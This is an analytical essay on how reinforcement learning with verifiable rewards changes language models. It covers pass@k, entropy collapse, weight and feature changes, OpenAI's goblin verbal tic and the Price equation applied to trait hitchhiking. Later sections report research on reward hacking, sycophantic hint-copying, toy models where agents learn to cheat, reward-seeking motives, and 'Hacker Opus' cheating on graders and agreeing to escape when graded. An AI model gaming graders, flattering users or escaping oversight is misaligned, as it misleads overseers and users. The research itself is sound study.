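A model given many attempts at a problem can get it right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, and almost certainly in 8,192. Programming problems are less likely to be solved by luck, since guesses rarely pass a full set of tests, and Yue and colleagues found the same pattern there. For maths, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems the models rarely solved. On AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found that the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six rarely solved problems, and the trained model for four of six.

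Even careful readers can accept flawed reasoning as correct. Yue and colleagues print one base-model solution as an example of correct reasoning. The problem gives the number of people who own each of four items and asks how many own all four. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The method is sound, but the final answer of 73 is right only because the two errors happen to cancel.

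A larger difficulty is that pass@k measures whole solutions, which usually depend on several concepts. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so even 16,384 attempts would probably produce no solution. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 12% of the time. This would look like a new ability on the test, even though the base model could already do every step.

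Comparing scores after many attempts can also miss a concept that the trained model has gained. A base model might solve a graph-colouring puzzle once in 2,048 attempts by trial and error, while the trained model recognises which point to colour first. The trained model would then have a concept that the base model lacked, but with enough attempts the two would get the same score. So the losses that Yue and Wu found are good evidence that training narrows what a model can produce, but much weaker evidence about which concepts it has.

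### Checking and backtracking before any reward

Models trained with RLVR often check their work and start again when they find a mistake. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, DeepSeek-R1 developed this self-reflection spontaneously during training. Yue and colleagues cite three studies that trace this behaviour to base models instead. Their own example supports this. The base model that solved the ownership problem first got a negative number of people, wrote that there must be an error, and tried another approach.

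If a model already checks its work occasionally, GRPO can make it do so more often. When 2% of its answers include a check, about 15% of groups of eight will contain at least one answer with a check. Those answers will tend to have positive advantages if checking improves the chance of a correct result. Reward can't reinforce checking in a model that never does it. The base model's existing behaviour may therefore determine which strategies training can develop. Making checking more frequent doesn't make it a habit in the strict sense, though, since the model might stop if checking no longer helped.

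*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) looks for the internal causes of these behaviours. It searches for features that make a model more or less likely to write "wait", then alters them to see how the model's reasoning changes. It compares a base model with one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so any difference between the two comes from copying another model's reasoning and not directly from reward.

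### Falling entropy

As training reinforces some answers, the model's choices usually become less varied. Researchers measure this with the entropy of the probabilities $p(v)$ that the model gives to each possible next token $v$:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one has a 99% chance and the other 1%. Wu and colleagues cite Ganqu Cui and colleagues (2025) for the finding that entropy falls sharply early in RLVR training. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes this "entropy collapse" as a model becoming overconfident too soon and losing its ability to explore.

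Collapse is especially harmful to GRPO, because a group of nearly identical answers usually gets identical rewards and so gives no signal. *Scaling Up RL* reports that choosing tokens more randomly only delayed the decline. Penalizing the model for moving away from the reference policy worked better, as did raising the upper limit on updates. With the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.2, one update can raise a token's probability from 1% to about 1.2%. An upper limit of 0.4 allows 1.4%, so unlikely tokens can become likely in fewer updates. The penalty eventually held back learning, so the researchers occasionally replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model.

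Lower entropy doesn't fully explain the lost solutions. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's choices more random, until their entropy matched the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts. Wu and colleagues found that a model's wording can become less predictable while its final answers become more predictable. In the ProRL model, the average entropy of each token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, which is roughly a change from 3.7 equally likely answers to 1.9.

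### Changes in the weights

Comparing weights before and after training avoids the problem of luck. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted the base model's weights from the trained model's to get an update matrix $\Delta W$ for each part of the network. They then kept only its strongest component:

$$\Delta W^{(1)} = \sigma_1\,\mathbf{u}_1\mathbf{v}_1^{\top}$$

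This component responds to one direction of incoming activity, $\mathbf{v}_1$, and adds to one direction of outgoing activity, $\mathbf{u}_1$, with strength $\sigma_1$. When the researchers scaled it up to the size of the full update and added it to the base model, they recovered on average 99.17% of the trained model's reasoning performance. Models trained by copying worked solutions needed many more components, and their updates were 10 to 100 times larger.

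Cai and colleagues describe this as recovering over 99% of the *gains*, but their main measure divides one model's accuracy by the other's. If training raised accuracy from 60% to 65%, a model with 99% of the final accuracy would score 64.35% and recover only 87% of the gain. The result is still striking, and it fits the idea that reward mostly strengthens existing computations. But it doesn't rule out new concepts, because even a one-direction change in each of many matrices could combine old features into something new.

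### Changes in the features

In Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, the comparison concerns internal features. The researchers trained two copies of the same base model on the same maths data, one with reinforcement learning and one by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates complete solutions. To compare the copies with the base model, they used a sparse crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activity of two or more models with one shared list of features. Each feature $k$ has a separate set of output weights for each model, and their sizes show where the feature matters:

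$$\text{NRN}_k = \frac{\lVert W_k^{\text{trained}}\rVert_1}{\lVert W_k^{\text{base}}\rVert_1 + \lVert W_k^{\text{trained}}\rVert_1}$$

A score of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both models, and a score near 1 means it exists almost only in the trained one. Most features scored about 0.5 after either kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced few near either extreme. But the score compares only the sizes of the weights, so a feature could count as shared even if its direction had changed.

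The features most specific to the reinforcement-trained model also kept changing from one checkpoint to the next, while those from supervised fine-tuning soon stabilized. This is weaker evidence, because each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and Shi and colleagues warn that features from separate crosscoders don't necessarily correspond.

They then looked for features responsible for the benefits of maths training beyond maths. They took general-knowledge questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right, and selected the features that were more active in the trained model on all five sets of questions. This left 50 features in a 4B model and 16 in a 7B model. Switching these features off made the trained models fail between 14% and 46% of the questions, and strengthening them in the base models made those models answer between 12.5% and 56% correctly.

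The choice of questions makes both effects look larger. The base model had answered all of them wrong and the trained model had answered all of them right, so any disturbance could only raise the base model's score and lower the trained model's. On a question with four options, a base model that switched at random from its wrong answer to another would be right a third of the time. Repeating the experiment with the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. Shi and colleagues did find effects in the same directions on two sets of questions that they hadn't used to select the features.

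If the effect survives such a control, it suggests that the base model already had these features but didn't use them enough. If a concept is something an agent both represents and uses, reward could then give a language model a new concept without a new feature, by making its answers depend on a property that was already readable in the base model.

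## Why do language models pick up habits nobody meant to reward?

GRPO gives every token in a successful answer the same credit, so a phrase that often accompanies success can become more common without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) details one case, in which the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often over several generations. OpenAI calls this a habit, in the everyday sense.

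### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked for the word to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, though neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

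The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the prompt for the "Nerdy" one asked for playful language and an enjoyment of the world's strangeness. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

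The prompt explained some of this, but not why mentions of goblins increased from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the reward it had used to train the Nerdy personality. Researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The outputs that mentioned the creatures tended to score higher on the Nerdy reward in 76.2% of the datasets.

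That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if 4% of Nerdy answers and 0.05% of other answers mentioned a goblin, doubling both rates would bring them to 8% and 0.1%. Most goblin mentions would still come from Nerdy answers, but the model would also have learned to mention goblins more often without the prompt.

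OpenAI also describes a loop that could spread the words further. Reward makes playful answers more common, and some of these mention goblins. Developers then reuse the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model learns to imitate them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

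OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause of the habit. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to the Codex prompt.

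### Other possible causes

The Nerdy reward is a likely cause, but OpenAI doesn't report training the same model with and without it. A different reward that favoured whimsical answers everywhere could also have raised both rates together. The 76.2% figure reflects only the direction of the effect in each dataset, not its size. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, and there could have been as few as 21.

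The drop in March is weak evidence too, because retiring the Nerdy personality would have removed nearly two-thirds of the goblins even if the model's weights had stayed the same. The rise in GPT-5.5 fits the proposed loop better, since that model had goblins in its fine-tuning data and no Nerdy personality. To show that the data caused the rise, OpenAI would have had to train another copy without those examples.

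How well filtering works is also uncertain, because a trait can survive a filter that removes only its most recognisable signs. A filter for "goblin" and "gremlin" would miss the pigeons, and a filter for a longer list of creatures would still leave the underlying tendency to make whimsical comparisons.

### The Price equation

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how such traits spread with an equation from evolutionary biology. They define a trait as anything a researcher can score in an input and output. For example, the score $s(x,a)$ might be 1 if answer $a$ to prompt $x$ mentions a goblin and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level $T_t$ is the average score at training step $t$, and the weight $\omega_t$ measures how much one update changes the probability of an answer:

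$$T_t = \sum_{(x,a)} \Pr\nolimits_t(x,a)\,s(x,a), \qquad \omega_t(x,a) = \frac{\Pr_{t+1}(x,a)}{\Pr_t(x,a)}$$

After the update, the average score is the old average with each answer multiplied by its weight, $\mathbb{E}[\omega_t s]$. The new probabilities must add up to 1, so the average weight $\mathbb{E}[\omega_t]$ is 1. The change in the trait is therefore

$$\Delta T_t = \mathbb{E}[\omega_t s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}[\omega_t s] - \mathbb{E}[\omega_t]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}(\omega_t, s)$$

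A trait rises if the answers that have it tend to gain probability, whatever the reason. If the score of a given answer can itself change by $\Delta s_t$, there is a second term:

$$\Delta T_t = \underbrace{\text{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes between generations. For goblin mentions, the transmission term is zero, because updating the model doesn't change whether a given text mentions a goblin. The term can be nonzero for a trait inside the network, such as the activity of a feature, because the update can change how active the feature is on the same text.

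Suppose 10% of a model's answers mention a goblin, and one update gives each of them a weight of 1.2. The other answers must then have an average weight of 0.88/0.9, or about 0.98. The covariance between weight and mentioning a goblin is 0.1 × 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.02, so goblins rise to 12% of answers. The update multiplies the odds of a goblin (the share of answers with one divided by the share without) by about 1.23. If every later update multiplied the odds by the same amount, goblins would appear in about 46% of answers after ten updates.

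With a fixed set of prompts, the weights also average 1 over the answers to each prompt, so goblins can become more common only if answers with goblins become more likely relative to other answers to the same prompt. The prompt alone could cause the concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses, so that concentration is not evidence of selection. OpenAI's comparison of outputs for the same task is the right kind of evidence.

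Soubki and colleagues call it "trait hitchhiking" when training raises or lowers a trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target. They compare it with Dmitry Belyaev's breeding of silver foxes. He selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

### Tables, hints and hidden features

The first experiment used a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Every answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of reward, and a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. The Price equation necessarily matched these changes exactly, because in a complete table its two sides are the same calculation. The useful finding is that a sample of answers is enough to estimate the total change closely. With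 at least 64 sampled answers per update, the estimate was off by at most 0.0052.

The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options and a hint from a user, such as "My guess is B." The model earned a reward only for the correct answer, and the researchers varied how often the hint was correct. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model each of 512 test questions with two different wrong hints, $h$ and $h'$, and calculated

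$$D = \Pr(\text{answer } h \mid \text{hint } h) - \Pr(\text{answer } h \mid \text{hint } h')$$

averaged over the questions. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

| Hints correct in training | Effect of a wrong hint after 100 updates |
|---|---|
| No hints | Near zero |
| 10% | Near zero |
| 25% | Near zero |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | The model follows almost every wrong hint |

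In every condition, the average Price estimate was within 0.033 of the measured change. This supports the method, but copying hints is a poor example of a trait that merely accompanies success, because copying can itself raise the success rate. With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, while copying a hint that is correct half the time is right 50% of the time. The model was rewarded for copying, just as the agents in CoinRun were rewarded for running to the end of the level. When hints are correct 10% of the time, avoiding the hinted option and guessing among the other three would be right 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among all four, so the model had little to gain from using the hint.

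Soubki and colleagues also followed 15 sparse autoencoder features in another model while it trained on arithmetic word problems. They updated only the layers after the one they measured, which kept the transmission term at zero. The Price estimates correlated with the observed changes at 0.98. Features that were more active in correct answers before training generally rose, and those more active in wrong answers generally fell. These changes levelled off after three to five updates, while the model kept improving on the problems. A feature's initial correlation with correct answers therefore indicated the direction of its change, but not how long the change would last.

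### Accounting and forecasting

The Price equation can't forecast a trait by itself, because the weights depend on the probabilities after the update. Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting mechanism for this reason. To predict the next ten updates, a researcher has to add an assumption about how the weights will change. In the goblin example, three assumptions agree about the first update and then diverge:

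| Assumption about later updates | After 1 update | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with goblins always have a weight of 1.2 | 12% | 25% | 62% |
| Every update multiplies the odds by 1.23 | 12% | 24% | 46% |
| Growth also depends on how common goblins are | 12% | 33% | 85% |

All three paths satisfy the Price equation. The first can't continue for long, because it would put goblins in more than 100% of answers by the thirteenth update.

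The last row uses a formula from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Under GRPO, the more often a behaviour appears, the more often training can reinforce it. If a fraction $\pi$ of answers show the behaviour, and $\bar{A}$ is their average advantage, one batch adds

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\,\pi\bar{A}$$

to the logarithm of the behaviour's weight, where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. Answers without the behaviour get a push in the opposite direction. Together, the two pushes change the logarithm of the odds, $L$, at the rate

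$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $g$ is the difference in average advantage between answers with the behaviour and answers without it. With the same $g$, a behaviour in 1% of answers gains log-odds about nine times more slowly than one in 10%.

The Beam researchers compared predictions from the checkpoint before reinforcement learning with the results of 318 training runs. How common a behaviour was at the start helped predict the results, but adding its advantage under the reward made the predictions more accurate. These predictions concerned parts of the reward that targeted particular principles, so they are better evidence about intended traits than about accidental ones.

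### Starting probabilities

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* is about what happens to a trait that doesn't affect the reward. As in the Beam formula, the push on an action is its probability multiplied by its advantage. Two actions that earn the same reward have the same advantage, so the more common one gets the larger push and its lead grows.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct and plain, 10% are correct and mention a goblin, and 30% are wrong. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.7 and both kinds of correct answer have an advantage of 0.3. With a step size of 1, the logits change by 0.18 for plain correct answers, 0.03 for answers with a goblin and −0.21 for wrong answers. After the update, plain correct answers rise to 67.5%, but answers with a goblin fall to 9.7%, even though all of them were correct.

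Under this model, a rare quirk shouldn't spread unless something favours it, which fits OpenAI's suspicion of the Nerdy reward. But the example treats all goblin answers as a single action. If training adjusted each answer separately, as in the table used by Soubki and colleagues, a trait the reward ignored wouldn't be at a disadvantage just because it was rare. A language model neither treats all goblin answers as one action nor adjusts each answer separately, because all its answers share the same weights.

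Chance also affects which habits a model picks up when training uses small groups of answers. In Geodesic's simulations, two equally good actions that started with equal probability often ended with very different probabilities, because whichever appeared more in the first few samples became more likely. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this effect. A trait that doesn't affect the reward could therefore be common in one run and rare in another.

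Training can temporarily favour a behaviour that earns less reward if that behaviour starts out more common than the alternative. In Geodesic's example, an agent can solve 80% of its tasks honestly or get the full reward on all of them by cheating. If both methods start out equally common, the agent learns to cheat. If cheating starts out rare, the agent first learns to work honestly, but with enough further training it still learns to cheat. Geodesic stresses that toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

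### Finding the pressure behind a trait

A covariance can also reflect several causes. Suppose 40% of Nerdy answers are playful, a fifth of those mention a goblin, and no other answers do. If an update gives playful answers a weight of 1.3 and the others 0.8, the share of answers mentioning goblins rises from 8% to 10.4%. Playful answers get the same weight with or without a goblin, so the rise comes entirely from the update favouring playfulness. OpenAI's audit compared answers with and without the creature words, but the company doesn't say whether the two groups were equally playful.

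Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for studying why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. The framework describes those pressures quantitatively so that researchers can test explanations that so far have mostly been argued over. The paper reports that the framework was verified empirically across different training pipelines. The practical aim is to find and change what makes misaligned traits more common, instead of suppressing each trait after it appears.

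Attributing a change to its causes only describes the training run that happened. If OpenAI had left out the Nerdy reward from the start, the other training pressures would have acted on a different model, and only retraining could show how often that model would still mention goblins.

### Motives that earn the same reward

According to the behavioural selection model, a motivation becomes more common if it leads to behaviour that earns reward, whether or not the designers wanted it. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes a version in which a model can act on several motivations in each kind of task. In this version, rewarding a behaviour makes the model better at it and strengthens the motivation behind it at the expense of the others. Both changes carry over to other tasks in proportion to how similar those tasks are to the original.

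*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours reward-seeking, in which a model reasons explicitly about what will earn reward. A trick that works in only one task is reinforced only there, while reasoning about reward can be reinforced in every task. If the tasks are varied enough, reward-seeking can therefore take over in the toy model even if it is very unlikely at first. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that a motivation may also take over because it improves faster than the others, even if it earns less reward at first.

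The Price equation and Trait Selection Decomposition start from a measurable trait, and motives are hard to measure. Geodesic illustrates the problem with an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking that complete the training task equally well but lead to different behavior elsewhere. Whichever was more common at the start came to dominate. The reward curves looked the same in every case, so counting successful answers would not have revealed which way of thinking was growing.

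Evidence about real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test that uses invented documents to teach a model what its grader favors and what another authority, such as the user or the law, favors. Researchers apply the test to checkpoints from different stages of RLVR and compare which of the two the model tries to please. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried but failed to replicate the original finding with Olmo 3, an open model, though this was an informal project on one family of models. The result could also fit the toy model if Olmo's tasks weren't varied enough, so the toy model will be hard to refute until researchers can say in advance how much variety is enough.

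### Broad and narrow spread

The goblin habit spread from one personality to others, but it isn't obvious how far any trait will spread. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, a result they called "emergent misalignment". Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a follow-up in which a model trained to use 19th-century bird names also expressed 19th-century opinions about women. Both models were trained to imitate examples, so these results don't show that reward has the same effect.

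OpenAI's June 2026 study of beneficial traits used reinforcement learning. The researchers wrote realistic conversations about health, law, education and other fields to test traits such as honesty and openness to correction, often under pressure or with competing incentives. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary training. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, which covered areas such as deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone improved results outside health, and training without health or science material improved results on health.

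Harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning also had less effect on this model than on the baseline, though it still followed helpful instructions as well as before. The count of 44 doesn't show how large the improvements were, and scores on related benchmarks may rise together. The transfer between health and other fields is stronger evidence that the traits generalize, because the model had to apply them in situations unlike those it had trained on.

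In an Anthropic study from August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues found a narrower effect. According to Astral Codex Ten, they deliberately trained a version of Claude in the worst environments they could find, including flawed or impossible tasks that encouraged cheating. The resulting model, which they named "Hacker Opus", cheated readily on graded tasks. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it would do such things when the researchers said it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

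These results are compatible if a trait spreads throughout the category of situations the model attaches it to, but not beyond it. For example, "be honest with people" applies in both medicine and law, while "get past the grader" applies only where there is a grader. Adding a grader to an ethical question tested this directly. It changed the apparent category of the situation, and the model's behaviour changed too. Evans and colleagues similarly found that a model could write insecure code without becoming harmful in general when the user requested it for a cybersecurity class. Nobody has yet located such a category in the internal activity of these models and altered it.

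Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer, proposes that "reflexes" such as a sensational writing style, which need no deliberation, spread from training to ordinary use, while elaborate plans to beat a benchmark stay confined to benchmarks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes between kinds of grader instead. In his account, a model can hack an automatic checker but can only flatter or mislead a grader that applies looser criteria, and it treats human users more like the second kind. The goblins fit Nostalgebraist's proposal, since they are a matter of style and did spread. They also fit Schulman's if the Nerdy reward came from a grader that judged style.

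### Do the goblins pass the test for a habit?

None of these findings meets the devaluation standard, which requires a habit to continue after its outcome has lost its value. GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins after OpenAI removed the reward for them from its training, but it had begun training before then, with goblins in its data, and had never learned that they were worthless.

The instruction in Codex comes closer, because it tells a model with fixed weights that creatures are unwelcome, but OpenAI doesn't report how many creatures still appeared. Astral Codex Ten's example of a reflex comes closer still. It claims that Claude keeps up its sensational style even after a user has objected a hundred times. But this is an anecdote, and a model might continue because it doesn't recognise the style in its own writing. Asking it to pick out sensational sentences in a finished text would help rule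 that out.

Hacker Opus stopped cheating when there was no grader, but its cheating could still have been a habit. A habit needs its trigger, and removing the grader removed the trigger along with the reward. A devaluation test would leave the grader visible and tell the model that nobody will use the grade. If the model stopped cheating, it had been cheating for the grade. If it kept cheating while correctly reporting that the grade no longer counted, the sight of a grader would be triggering the cheating.

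Geodesic proposes an experiment that could supply the missing control for verbal tics. Researchers would fine-tune a model to call software bugs "goblins" in its reasoning, vary how often it does so, and then train it on coding with a reward that ignores the word. To test for a habit as well, they could include instructions that sometimes welcome mentions of creatures and sometimes forbid them, and save checkpoints during training. If the model called a growing share of bugs "goblins" despite the ban, but could still obey new bans on other words, that would be evidence that practice had made this response less sensitive to its consequences.
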